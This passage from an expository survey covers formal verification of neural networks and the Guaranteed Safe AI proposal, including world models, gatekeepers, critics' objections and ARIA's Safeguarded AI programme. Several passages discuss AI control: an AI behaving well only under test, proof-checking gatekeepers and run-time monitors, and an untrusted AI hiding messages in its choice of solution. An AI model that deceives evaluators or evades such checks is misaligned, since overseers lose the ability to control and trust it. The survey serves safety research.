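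Proving the properties over whole regions was much harder. For each class, the team used the smallest box that contains the vectors of all images the classifier assigns to that class. Such a box also contains many vectors that no image produces. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, w₁ and w₂, which are equal in every real image and range from 0 to 1, and suppose "wheels" exceeds "ears" by 0.1 + w₂ − w₁. The property that "wheels" exceeds "ears" then holds for every real image, but at the corner (1, 0) of the box, "wheels" is 0.9 below "ears".

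Using only correctly classified images made the violations smaller, as did splitting the truck images into 11 groups with similar neuron patterns. But every property held in only three boxes, each containing a single vector. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness, and suggest checking the properties at run time instead. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) continues this line of work.

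### The embedding gap

People state properties about roads, signs and sentences, but verifiers check conditions on vectors. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about vectors with proofs about the things they represent.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide in a changing crosswind. If p is the car's distance from the centre, p′ its previous distance, and c the network's output, the next distance is

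2p − p′ + c + the change in wind.

The network receives only the sensor readings s and s′ of these distances, each wrong by at most 0.25 m. The team requires that |c + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre. The sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind changes by at most 1 per step. The next distance is therefore below 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 m, so the same argument applies to the following step.

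The network's inputs are not in metres, however, because a preprocessing step rescales the range from −4 to 4 m to numbers x and x′ between 0 and 1. The condition that the verifier checks is therefore

2.75 < c + 16x − 8x′ < 5.25, for x and x′ between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

A road-safety expert could judge the version in metres but not this one. If engineers translate the property by hand for each tool, they have no proof that the versions agree. They can instead write it once, in metres, in a language called Vehicle. Vehicle's compiler produces the verifier's query, a loss function for training the network, and a version for Agda, the proof assistant the team used to prove that the car stays on the road. *Vancomycert* (2026) applies the same approach to a drug-delivery system, with properties stated in clinical units.

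This works because rescaling is a simple formula that the compiler can reverse. For text, *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must admit it is not human when a user asks. An encoder turns each question into a vector, and the verifier proves that a classifier recognises every vector within a small ball around the vector for "Are you a robot?" as a question about identity.

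Hardly any vectors in the ball are embeddings of actual sentences, so the proof may not cover any other phrasing of the question. A larger ball contains more sentences but is harder to verify, and it may include sentences with a different meaning. For example, a language model rephrased a message asking whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the encoder places this sentence inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as asking whether the chatbot is human.

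Casadio and colleagues obtained better regions by embedding several rephrasings of a sentence and drawing a rotated box around the embeddings. The boxes were easier to verify and contained more unseen sentences of the right kind, especially after training on them. Casadio and colleagues can measure how often sentences of the wrong kind fall inside a box, but they cannot rule them out.

Concept directions like those from CLIP may also work less well for text. In a pilot on 48 sentences, *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) found that a sentence's vector is not a weighted sum of the vectors of the statements it makes. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to language or vision, which lack clear criteria for correctness.

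### Proofs built from an interpretation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability means working out, from a network's weights, which steps the network carries out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such an interpretation to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each proof establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

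A brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The interpretation makes most of this work unnecessary. The network gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and it almost ignores the order of the numbers. Its output is mainly a weighted average of copies of these numbers, so it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The network is correct on an input if it is correct on every such sequence that has the same maximum and last number as the input and contains only numbers from the input.

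Shorter proofs use more of the interpretation. For instance, they group together all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. They also replace the table of attention weights with its strongest pattern, which is about 600 times as strong as the next, and bound the rest.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
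| At most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| A short proof with crude error bounds | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All the proofs are about the same networks, so the lost accuracy comes from what the interpretation leaves unexplained. The bound has to cover the case where unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof that cannot use the signs must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

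The same problem limits work on larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) aims to automate these proofs with a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity in many layers with one shared set of features. In the proof, each layer can multiply the previous layer's error by a constant K. If K is 2, an error can grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of one type but not for the whole model. A training penalty helped by making each neuron depend mostly on one feature. When only that feature was kept, a layer retained about 60% of its performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

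*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a more limited goal for vision models. It uses network verifiers to prove that a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour, agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs.

### The circularity objection

If a learned network defines "stop sign", its mistakes become part of the specification. A proof then shows that the network being verified agrees with the network that defines the term, but both may be wrong.

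Xie and colleagues reply that designers should train the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture. This helps, but less than it seems to. A successful proof shows that g misses every sign that f ignores. For two independently trained networks, this would be an unlikely coincidence unless f ignores very few signs, or the signs it ignores are hard for any network. A faded sign against a low sun is hard for any network, so separate training gives little protection in the conditions where a car is likely to miss a sign. A failed proof can be more informative, because a person can look at the counterexample and see which network is wrong.

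They also suggest that regulators could provide reference networks. A regulator could then test one network very thoroughly and apply it to every manufacturer's car. But the regulator needs labelled images to measure how often g misses a sign, and could measure f's failures directly by running f on the same images. The proof also covers images that nobody collected, but only those that g recognises, and nobody knows how many of the uncollected signs g would recognise.

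Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept map, so they validate the map on test images and leave out concepts that CLIP represents poorly. The objection is more serious for their method because it computes the concepts from the classifier's own vector. In one case, the classifier labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP identified the plane correctly from the image, but labelled it as a ship when given the classifier's vector through the fitted map. Similarly, if a car's network fails to detect a pedestrian, the predicate "pedestrian" may be false, and the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake" then holds even though the car drives on. This dependence is acceptable for explaining a classifier's decisions, but it defeats the purpose of a safety check.

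Gross and colleagues' proofs avoid the circularity because a wrong interpretation can weaken the bound but can't make the theorem false. But this works because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. A theorem about recognizing stop signs would still need a learned predicate or a finite set of labelled images to define the right answer.

People also make mistakes when they write formulas by hand, but an expert can read a formula such as |p| ≤ 10 and notice that the runway is narrower than that. An expert can't check a specification network this way, because its definition of a stop sign is spread over thousands of weights. The main way to find its mistakes is to test it on more images.

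## Guaranteed Safe AI and the case against it

The methods described so far work around the lack of a description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing one in mathematics, and requiring one for any AI system that could do serious harm. Seshia, one of the paper's 17 co-authors, had explained in 2017 why such descriptions are hard to write.

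Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI start from the limits of testing. Developers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. The proponents take civil engineering as their model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

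### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. The specification takes the system's policy and the world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates this number or a bound on it, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of range to public deliberation. In the strongest versions, the verifier also issues a certificate, a proof that anyone can check.

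The stop-sign car has a world model (the equations of motion), a specification (the car never passes the sign), and a verifier (the theorem prover KeYmaera X). It still doesn't meet the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI because its world model leaves out the camera, and the definition requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

The AI can remain a black box. For example, an AI that runs a power grid could propose a schedule together with a proof that the schedule keeps the grid stable in the world model. A gatekeeper, a small trusted program between the AI and the grid, checks the proof and blocks the schedule if the proof is invalid. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one.

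The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal also includes a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system that takes over if the two diverge. A certificate can cover a limited period, after which the system needs a new one or must switch to a safe mode.

### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scale for world models has six levels.

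| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI help, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law |
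| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world |

On this scale, the GANs used in place of cameras and the latent world models are both at Level 1. One system can mix levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for sensors and a weaker level for social behaviour. For a camera, Level 5 would require a proof that holds for any image, and no such proof exists for the taxiing aircraft. A vehicle that steers by camera therefore needs a model of its sensor map at Level 3 or 4.

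Specifications run from Level 0 (none) to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A hand-written rule for a limited property, such as |p| ≤ 10 for the aircraft, is Level 3. A logical rule that uses a neural network to define "stop sign" is Level 4. It is graded higher because such a rule could cover more, on the assumption that the network has learned the concept correctly.

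Concepts like "harm" are the hardest to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice harms somebody depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also consider rules that are stricter than safety requires, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world.

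The verifier's scale has eleven levels. The lowest are kinds of testing, the middle ones search for failures more and more systematically, and Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. At Level 10, people can also understand the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least Level 8. At that level, even if the search stops early, it is still possible to tell how much it has left uncovered.

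### How AI would help to write the model

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model of an economy, an ecosystem or a human user by hand, so they propose using AI to help.

A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, in which some steps draw a value at random with stated probabilities. A program for the stop-sign car might draw the weather, draw a braking rate that depends on the weather, and calculate the stopping distance. The advantage is that an expert can read the program and notice that it leaves out ice. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty.

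Bayesian learning would instead keep many theories at once and weight each by how well it explains the data. Suppose a car has made fifty stops, all on dry roads. These stops fit equally well with the theory that its brakes always deliver 5 m/s² and the theory that they deliver 5 m/s² on dry roads and 4 m/s² on wet ones. An ordinary network might learn only the first theory and confidently overestimate braking in the rain. A Bayesian learner keeps both, so the verifier has to allow for 4 m/s². Calculating the weights exactly is usually intractable, but neural networks can approximate them. More computation improves the approximation, but it doesn't help if nobody has proposed the theory about wet roads.

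The most ambitious approach is to derive the model from physics in steps, proving at each step that the simpler description is a sound abstraction of the more detailed one. This would give Level 4 but require an immense amount of computation.

AI would also do much of the proving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would learn little about the outside world and have no way to act in it, so they think it could become very good at proofs without becoming dangerous.

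### Two kinds of uncertainty

A world model can give probabilities for what will happen instead of an exact prediction. When the probabilities are unknown, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, it can return a set of probability distributions, and the guarantee must then hold for every distribution in the set.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a road in front of a car, and the chance of a collision is one in a million if the driver slows down and one in 1,000 if the driver does not. If exactly 10% of drivers fail to slow down, the risk per crossing is about 1 in 10,000. If the share is either 0% or 30%, with equal probability, the average risk is about 1 in 6,600. If the share is known only to lie between 0% and 30%, the verifier must assume 30%, which gives about 1 in 3,300. If there is no known limit on the share, the bound is 1 in 1,000.

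Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat human behaviour the same way. They doubt that a model of a person could be both accurate and readable, since an accurate one would amount to a general AI. A list of things the person might do is much easier to read. But if the list allows nearly everything, nearly every policy fails, which is the problem Seshia and colleagues described for rush-hour traffic.

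The model as a whole may also be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence outside the proof.

### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to the proposal from inside the field. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that searches for bugs by running programs on random inputs. He thinks formal methods belong in a portfolio of safety work, but that several papers claim far too much for them.

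He first points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than any verifier can usefully handle. This is correct, but it doesn't count against a gatekeeper that checks only the AI's output. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, largely agrees about the weights but replies that nobody has to prove anything about them. Her reply works if the output is something a world model can assess, such as a schedule for a power grid. She concedes that it wouldn't work for a chatbot, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

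Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that a world model moves the problem without solving it. Instead of showing directly that the system is safe, someone now has to show that the model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

Ammann answers that the model has to be sound, and that soundness is much easier to achieve than exactness. A model that is used only to show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. She also describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The engineers approximated the soft rubber on the bat, which was the hardest thing to simulate, with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players.

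This answers the complaint that the world is too complicated to describe in full. It doesn't remove the burden that Hatfield-Dodds describes, because "the temperature never exceeds 50 degrees" is still a claim about the world that needs evidence. Ammann acknowledges that the three springs came with no certified error bound, so the robot shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it is sound. A generous range also covers variation only in quantities that somebody has put in the model. If nobody had listed the time of day among the conditions for Boeing's taxiing system, no margin on the other conditions would have covered the aircraft's shadow.

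Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them openly. This is an advantage over a test suite whose assumptions nobody has written down, but a smaller one over threat modelling, which also involves writing them down and takes much less work. A proof adds the most where the danger comes from unforeseen combinations of known parts, as in software, because it covers every combination, but it adds little where the danger comes from something the model omits. Andrew Dickson, another critic, gives the example of landing on Mars. NASA engineers used formal tools on the Perseverance lander's software, but he cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

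Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is powerful enough to carry out a catastrophic plan reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This seems to me their weakest reply, because an attacker only needs to predict the result of one plan that works, while the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might propose.

They also rely on the run-time monitor to catch errors in the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors, but says that nobody would need one if the guarantee were real. However, a guarantee that depends on a condition is worth more when something checks that condition. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the backup controller can still recover from wherever the AI takes the system in the next step or two. The stop-sign car works this way, since it may do anything that keeps v² ≤ 2bd and can therefore always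 stop before the sign. But this design requires a safe state to return to. If an AI has released a chemical or published a document, the monitor may detect that the model was wrong, but no backup controller can undo the release or publication.

### Known laws and unknown bodies

Dickson's case rests on what scientists can model and measure today. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and he argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack the complete rules a verifier needs. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and an illness can last for years.

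Even with a perfect set of rules, a proof about the physical world requires initial conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require over a million petabytes. Dickson concludes that nobody will have the initial conditions for most of the AI threats people worry about.

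Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, replies that the fundamental laws are known. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for every experiment at everyday energies, and engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits built on top of them. He adds that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. For a weight on a spring without friction, the energy

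E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With E = 2 joules and k = 100 newtons per metre, that is 20 cm, however long it swings.

The example answers part of Dickson's objection about measurement. The proof needs only an upper limit on the weight's energy, not its exact position and speed, just as the stop-sign proof covers every starting point with v² ≤ 2bd. Ammann makes the same point about models that leave some quantities open. However, these proofs depend on a simple quantity that controls the behaviour, and nobody has found one for an immune system or a brain. Knowing the laws that govern every atom in a body doesn't provide one. In practice, scientists get from atoms to larger things partly by experiment, so the steps between levels are not the proofs that a Level 4 model requires.

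Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, and refuse to deploy any they can't prove safe, rather than verify the world as it is. This answers the objection for a chip, a lock or a program, because the designer chooses the rules, but it doesn't help with whatever the system acts on. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows its memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a model of that database that includes the bug.

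He also notes that engineers build safe bridges by following design rules, and suggests that AI-designed bridges could come with proofs that they follow the same rules. Such a proof would stop a careless designer from skipping a rule, but it would do less against one who wants the bridge to fall, because the rules are meant for well-intentioned designers and an adversary can look for gaps between them. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem with measurable substitutes for harm. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering rules won't withstand powerful adversaries, and wants richer models that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversary.

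### The case of DNA screening

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and a dangerous order could help someone make a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two quite different ways to prevent this. In one worked example, they imagine an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Its world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Elsewhere they suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

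The critics attack the first idea. Hatfield-Dodds says it requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and points out that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body together.

Ammann replies that the question can be narrowed, because showing that a virus cannot enter a human cell is enough to show that it cannot infect people. A computer would model each protein that the sequence encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the sequence passes. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, which she accepts as a consequence of using a sound over-approximation.

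The question is certainly much smaller than a simulation of a body, so Dickson's estimate of the work doesn't apply to it. But the model of each pair must never miss a real route into the cell, and accuracy on average doesn't guarantee that. A cautious model would also raise false alarms. If it raised one in every 1,000 comparisons and a sequence needed 50,000 comparisons, a harmless sequence would set off about 50 alarms, and almost nothing would pass. Ammann expects the first filter to be too broad, and would follow it with a search for antibodies against each suspicious protein, so that the machine refuses only the sequences for which no antibody can be found. She says that all this is beyond current capabilities.

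Her question also covers only one kind of harm. The worked example includes toxic substances, and Dickson mentions DNA inserted into human cells by gene editing, neither of which has to enter a cell the way a virus does.

Omohundro defends the second idea, saying that he and his co-author Max Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically. The machine would make only signed sequences, and would erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. The theorem would then be about signatures and circuits, which people design and can describe exactly. This avoids the biological objection, and would be an improvement on machines that make whatever a customer types in. But the board would still have to judge, without a proof, whether a sequence is safe each time a researcher wants one that isn't on the list.

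Dickson has one objection that applies even to this version. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a machine still can't tell whether it accurately describes the physical machine, down to the last transistor. Ammann and Omohundro would answer with cryptographic identification and tamper-evident hardware. These can tie a proof to a device if the hardware is trustworthy, but establishing that again requires physical inspection.

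### What the replies leave of the proposal

The defenders' strongest replies all narrow the claim. Ammann recommends the approach for scientifically well-understood areas that aren't dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and thinks it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. The original examples were broader and included household robots and medical diagnosis. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates say guarantees are important because current or near-future AI needs them, but argue that they are feasible by pointing to closed, well-understood domains.

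Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the damage any hostile AI could do. She also proposes a way to use a powerful AI that nobody trusts. If the gatekeeper requires proof that a solution is both correct and unique, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of solution. Few practical tasks have exactly one solution, so she would also accept a limit on how much freedom the AI has in choosing.

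None of this restrains an AI whose owner doesn't use a gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds expects general machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks, and notes that a user can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that keeps asking it what to do next. Better proofs would not solve this problem, because it is one of adoption.

### What ARIA funded, and what it changed

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. It is a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple launched it, and work began in mid-2024. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine-learning research to train AI systems to use them, and applications. The aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement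 that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the main machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop to arrive soon without its help, and thought he would more likely than not have selected no team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

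ARIA had planned to demonstrate guarantees in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. In 2026, it cancelled the second round of funding for this work and moved the focus to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original aim was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carries much less risk than an open chat service. That aim assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says the pace of progress had proved false. ARIA also considers the need for verified tools most urgent in cybersecurity. Ammann has since taken over as programme director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

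The programme's second thesis, from May 2026, adds a political reason for the changes. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The stated reasons do not include world models proving infeasible, so the changes don't support the critics on that point. They do bring the programme closer to what its critics accept, since Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

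Cybersecurity also has the best record to build on. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the labour of proof, which scaled poorly with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this, and cites Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting a 16,000-line program, a task that would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it could supply missing models of physics and biology. Progress in programming fits that prediction but doesn't show how long it will take AI to supply those models.

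The aim is still to model more than software. The tools are meant to provide a common language for systems that combine software, continuous physics, chance and neural networks. This language should cover both known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so part of the funding goes to tools that help people audit them, for instance by showing surprising cases that a specification allows. She says it is still an open challenge for someone who receives a proof to know that it applies to the system in front of them, which was Dickson's objection about the machine on the bench.

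A funding call that ran until 1 July 2026 was about which security-critical systems teams could verify with current AI. It had two tracks, one for building and verifying components and one for attacking them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether a further call that year will extend the work beyond cybersecurity.

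## Whether a proof about a model holds for the real system

A safety proof shows that a system is safe if its model allows everything the real system does. The proof can't establish that this condition holds, so someone has to check it by measurement. For a car, this could mean measuring whether the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and whether distance estimates stay within 10% of the truth on the roads where it drives.

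For a single run, the proof therefore gives

P(the run is unsafe) ≤ P(the run leaves the model).

A run leaves the model if an estimate falls outside its perception contract, if the camera produces an image that the surrogate cannot, or if the road is slipperier than the equations allow. Many such runs still end safely, so the right-hand side may be much larger than the left. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, which amounts to claiming that the right-hand side is no easier to bound than the left. A simple calculation shows when he is right.

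### How much data the condition needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it has no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. For 300 such trials, it is about 1%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is no deadlier takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

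If engineers prove that the car cannot kill anyone unless its perception module violates its contract, they still have to show that violations are rarer than 1.09 per 100 million miles. That takes the same 275 million miles of driving, with instruments recording the true state throughout. The test would probably fail, because a network violates its contract far more often than a car kills someone.

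Counting images instead of miles doesn't reduce the driving required either. A car that travels at 30 mph and takes 20 images a second takes 2,400 images per mile. If any single bad estimate could be fatal, the permitted rate of bad estimates is about 4.5 per trillion images. Showing that the system meets this rate takes 660 billion correct estimates, which is again 275 million miles of driving.

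The split saves data only if the proof also shows which violations matter. In the stop-sign example, errors far from the sign are harmless. If the proof shows that a violation can be fatal on only one mile in 1,000, engineers can skip the other 999 and test 275,000 relevant miles. Or the proof may show that the car recovers from one or two misses and that a death requires three in a row. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 1 in 6,000 images is then low enough, and engineers could establish that rate by testing 18,000 images without a miss.

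| What the proof shows | What engineers must still assume | Failure-free data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Future driving resembles the test driving | 275 million miles |
| No death without a contract violation | The same | 275 million miles with known true states |
| Violations matter on one mile in 1,000 | The tested miles resemble the relevant miles on the road | 275,000 relevant miles |
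| A death takes three misses in a row | Misses are independent | 7.5 miles |

The last row is not credible. If the car meets a patch of fog that blinds the network for several seconds once in a million miles, 7.5 miles of testing will almost certainly miss it, and the car could kill people about 90 times as often as human drivers do. Ruling out all such causes, including ones nobody has thought of, would again take 275 million miles of testing.

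The third row is more believable because it relies on physics that engineers know well. A proof also lets them reuse data. When a team rewrites the controller, the miles already driven with the whole vehicle no longer describe the current car. But a computer can redo the proof, and the labelled images are still evidence about the unchanged network in the states they cover. Hatfield-Dodds's claim therefore holds for the data that rare conditions require, but not for all the data.

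### What happens when conditions change

Every figure in the table depends on the assumption that future driving comes from the same distribution as the test driving. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when familiar conditions occur in new proportions or new conditions appear.

The coverage of a conformal error bound can fall when operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data. Suppose 10% of the calibration images show fog, and the bound covers 99% of the clear images and 59% of the foggy ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, the guaranteed level. With the same network and the same bound, coverage drops to 79% in a month when half the images show fog, and to 59% on a day of continuous fog.

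Coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors. The share of fog rises by 40 percentage points in the foggy month, so an engineer who doesn't know how the bound performs in fog can guarantee only 55% coverage. An engineer who knows the new share of fog can give the foggy calibration images more weight and compute a wider bound that restores 95% coverage. But reweighting works only for conditions in the calibration data, so it can't correct for low sun on wet asphalt if the data contain no such images.

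### Checking an old model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues built a procedure to measure whether a model still fits when the system moves to a new environment. Their model divides the state space into tiles and stores, for each tile, an interval for the probability of each possible estimate. In the new environment, engineers record runs with known true states and count how often each estimate occurs in each tile. Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior, turns these counts into a distribution over the tile's true probabilities. The share of this distribution inside the stored intervals is the confidence that the model still fits in that tile.

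For a tile with only two outcomes, suppose the stored interval for the probability of a correct estimate is 85% to 95%. If the network is right on 9 of 10 new images, the confidence that the true rate lies in this interval is only 41%, because a result from so few images is compatible with many rates. The confidence is about 89% with 90 correct out of 100, and practically zero with 60 out of 100.

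The team first tried this on a simulated agent that has to come within 2 units of a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The agent has no camera, and random noise in its estimate of the waypoint's position stands in for perception errors. Model checking guaranteed a success rate of at least 69% from the far corner. In four data sets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant offset of 2.45 to 3 units in the estimates, success fell from 51% to 2.5% as the offset grew, and the confidence was always zero.

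The separation is perfect, but the test was easy because Peper and colleagues left out all offsets between 0 and 2.45. They could not say whether those environments still fitted the model, and an operator would most need help with cases like these. They also report the median confidence over all tiles rather than the minimum, because tiles with little data would lower the minimum. Half the tiles could therefore have a lower confidence than the one reported, and entering a single bad tile may be enough for a vehicle to crash. Their theorem is meant for the most conservative version of the method.

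In the second case study, a network estimates the car's position in the MountainCar task from images with added noise. The guaranteed chance of success was 99.9% from some starting states, such as high on the slope at top speed. But the validation images had the same noise level as the original ones, so the study didn't test the method under changed camera conditions.

### Whether learned models fail where real systems fail

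A world model can be useful for testing if the failures it predicts also happen in reality. A safety proof requires every real failure to appear in the model, because a verifier certifies the system as safe when it finds no failure in the model.

Akinwande and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues (2026) as evidence of transfer, but that work is about using world models to detect the failures of two-armed robots. Detecting failures doesn't establish that a model contains all the failures a verifier should look for.

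There is fairly good evidence for using world models in testing. *DreamTest* (2026) uses one to rank situations by how likely a learned controller is to fail in them, then checks the likeliest ones in an ordinary simulator, so a wrong prediction only wastes a simulation. On three tasks, its ranking beat the strongest alternative by 12% to 97% on a standard measure of precision and recall.

Learned models can also get overall success rates about right. *WoVR+* (2026) compared two robot controllers on three tasks, with 120 runs in the learned model and 120 on the real robot for each pairing of controller and task. The success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97. This agreement is strong, although with only six pairings, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.74 to almost 1.

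Two systems can fail equally often in different ways. *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives the example of a robot stacking bowls. In the reference run, the robot fails while placing the third bowl, but in the learned model it fails to pick up the first. Both runs count as failures, so the success rates match, but an engineer who used the model to fix the problem would work on the wrong part of the task.

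The models are also often too optimistic. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that when a robot fails to make proper contact with an object, pretrained world models barely outperform a predictor that assumes nothing will change. This is probably because recordings of robots contain mostly successes. Training on some of the benchmark's 62,000 simulated trajectories improved the predictions and also helped on real video. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested whether such repairs extend to kinds of failure left out of the retraining. The repairs extended partly to weak grips and early releases. For oscillating contact, predictions did not improve in one test group, and the other group had only 13 such failures. A verifier can't rely much on a repair that works mainly for the kinds of failure included in the retraining.

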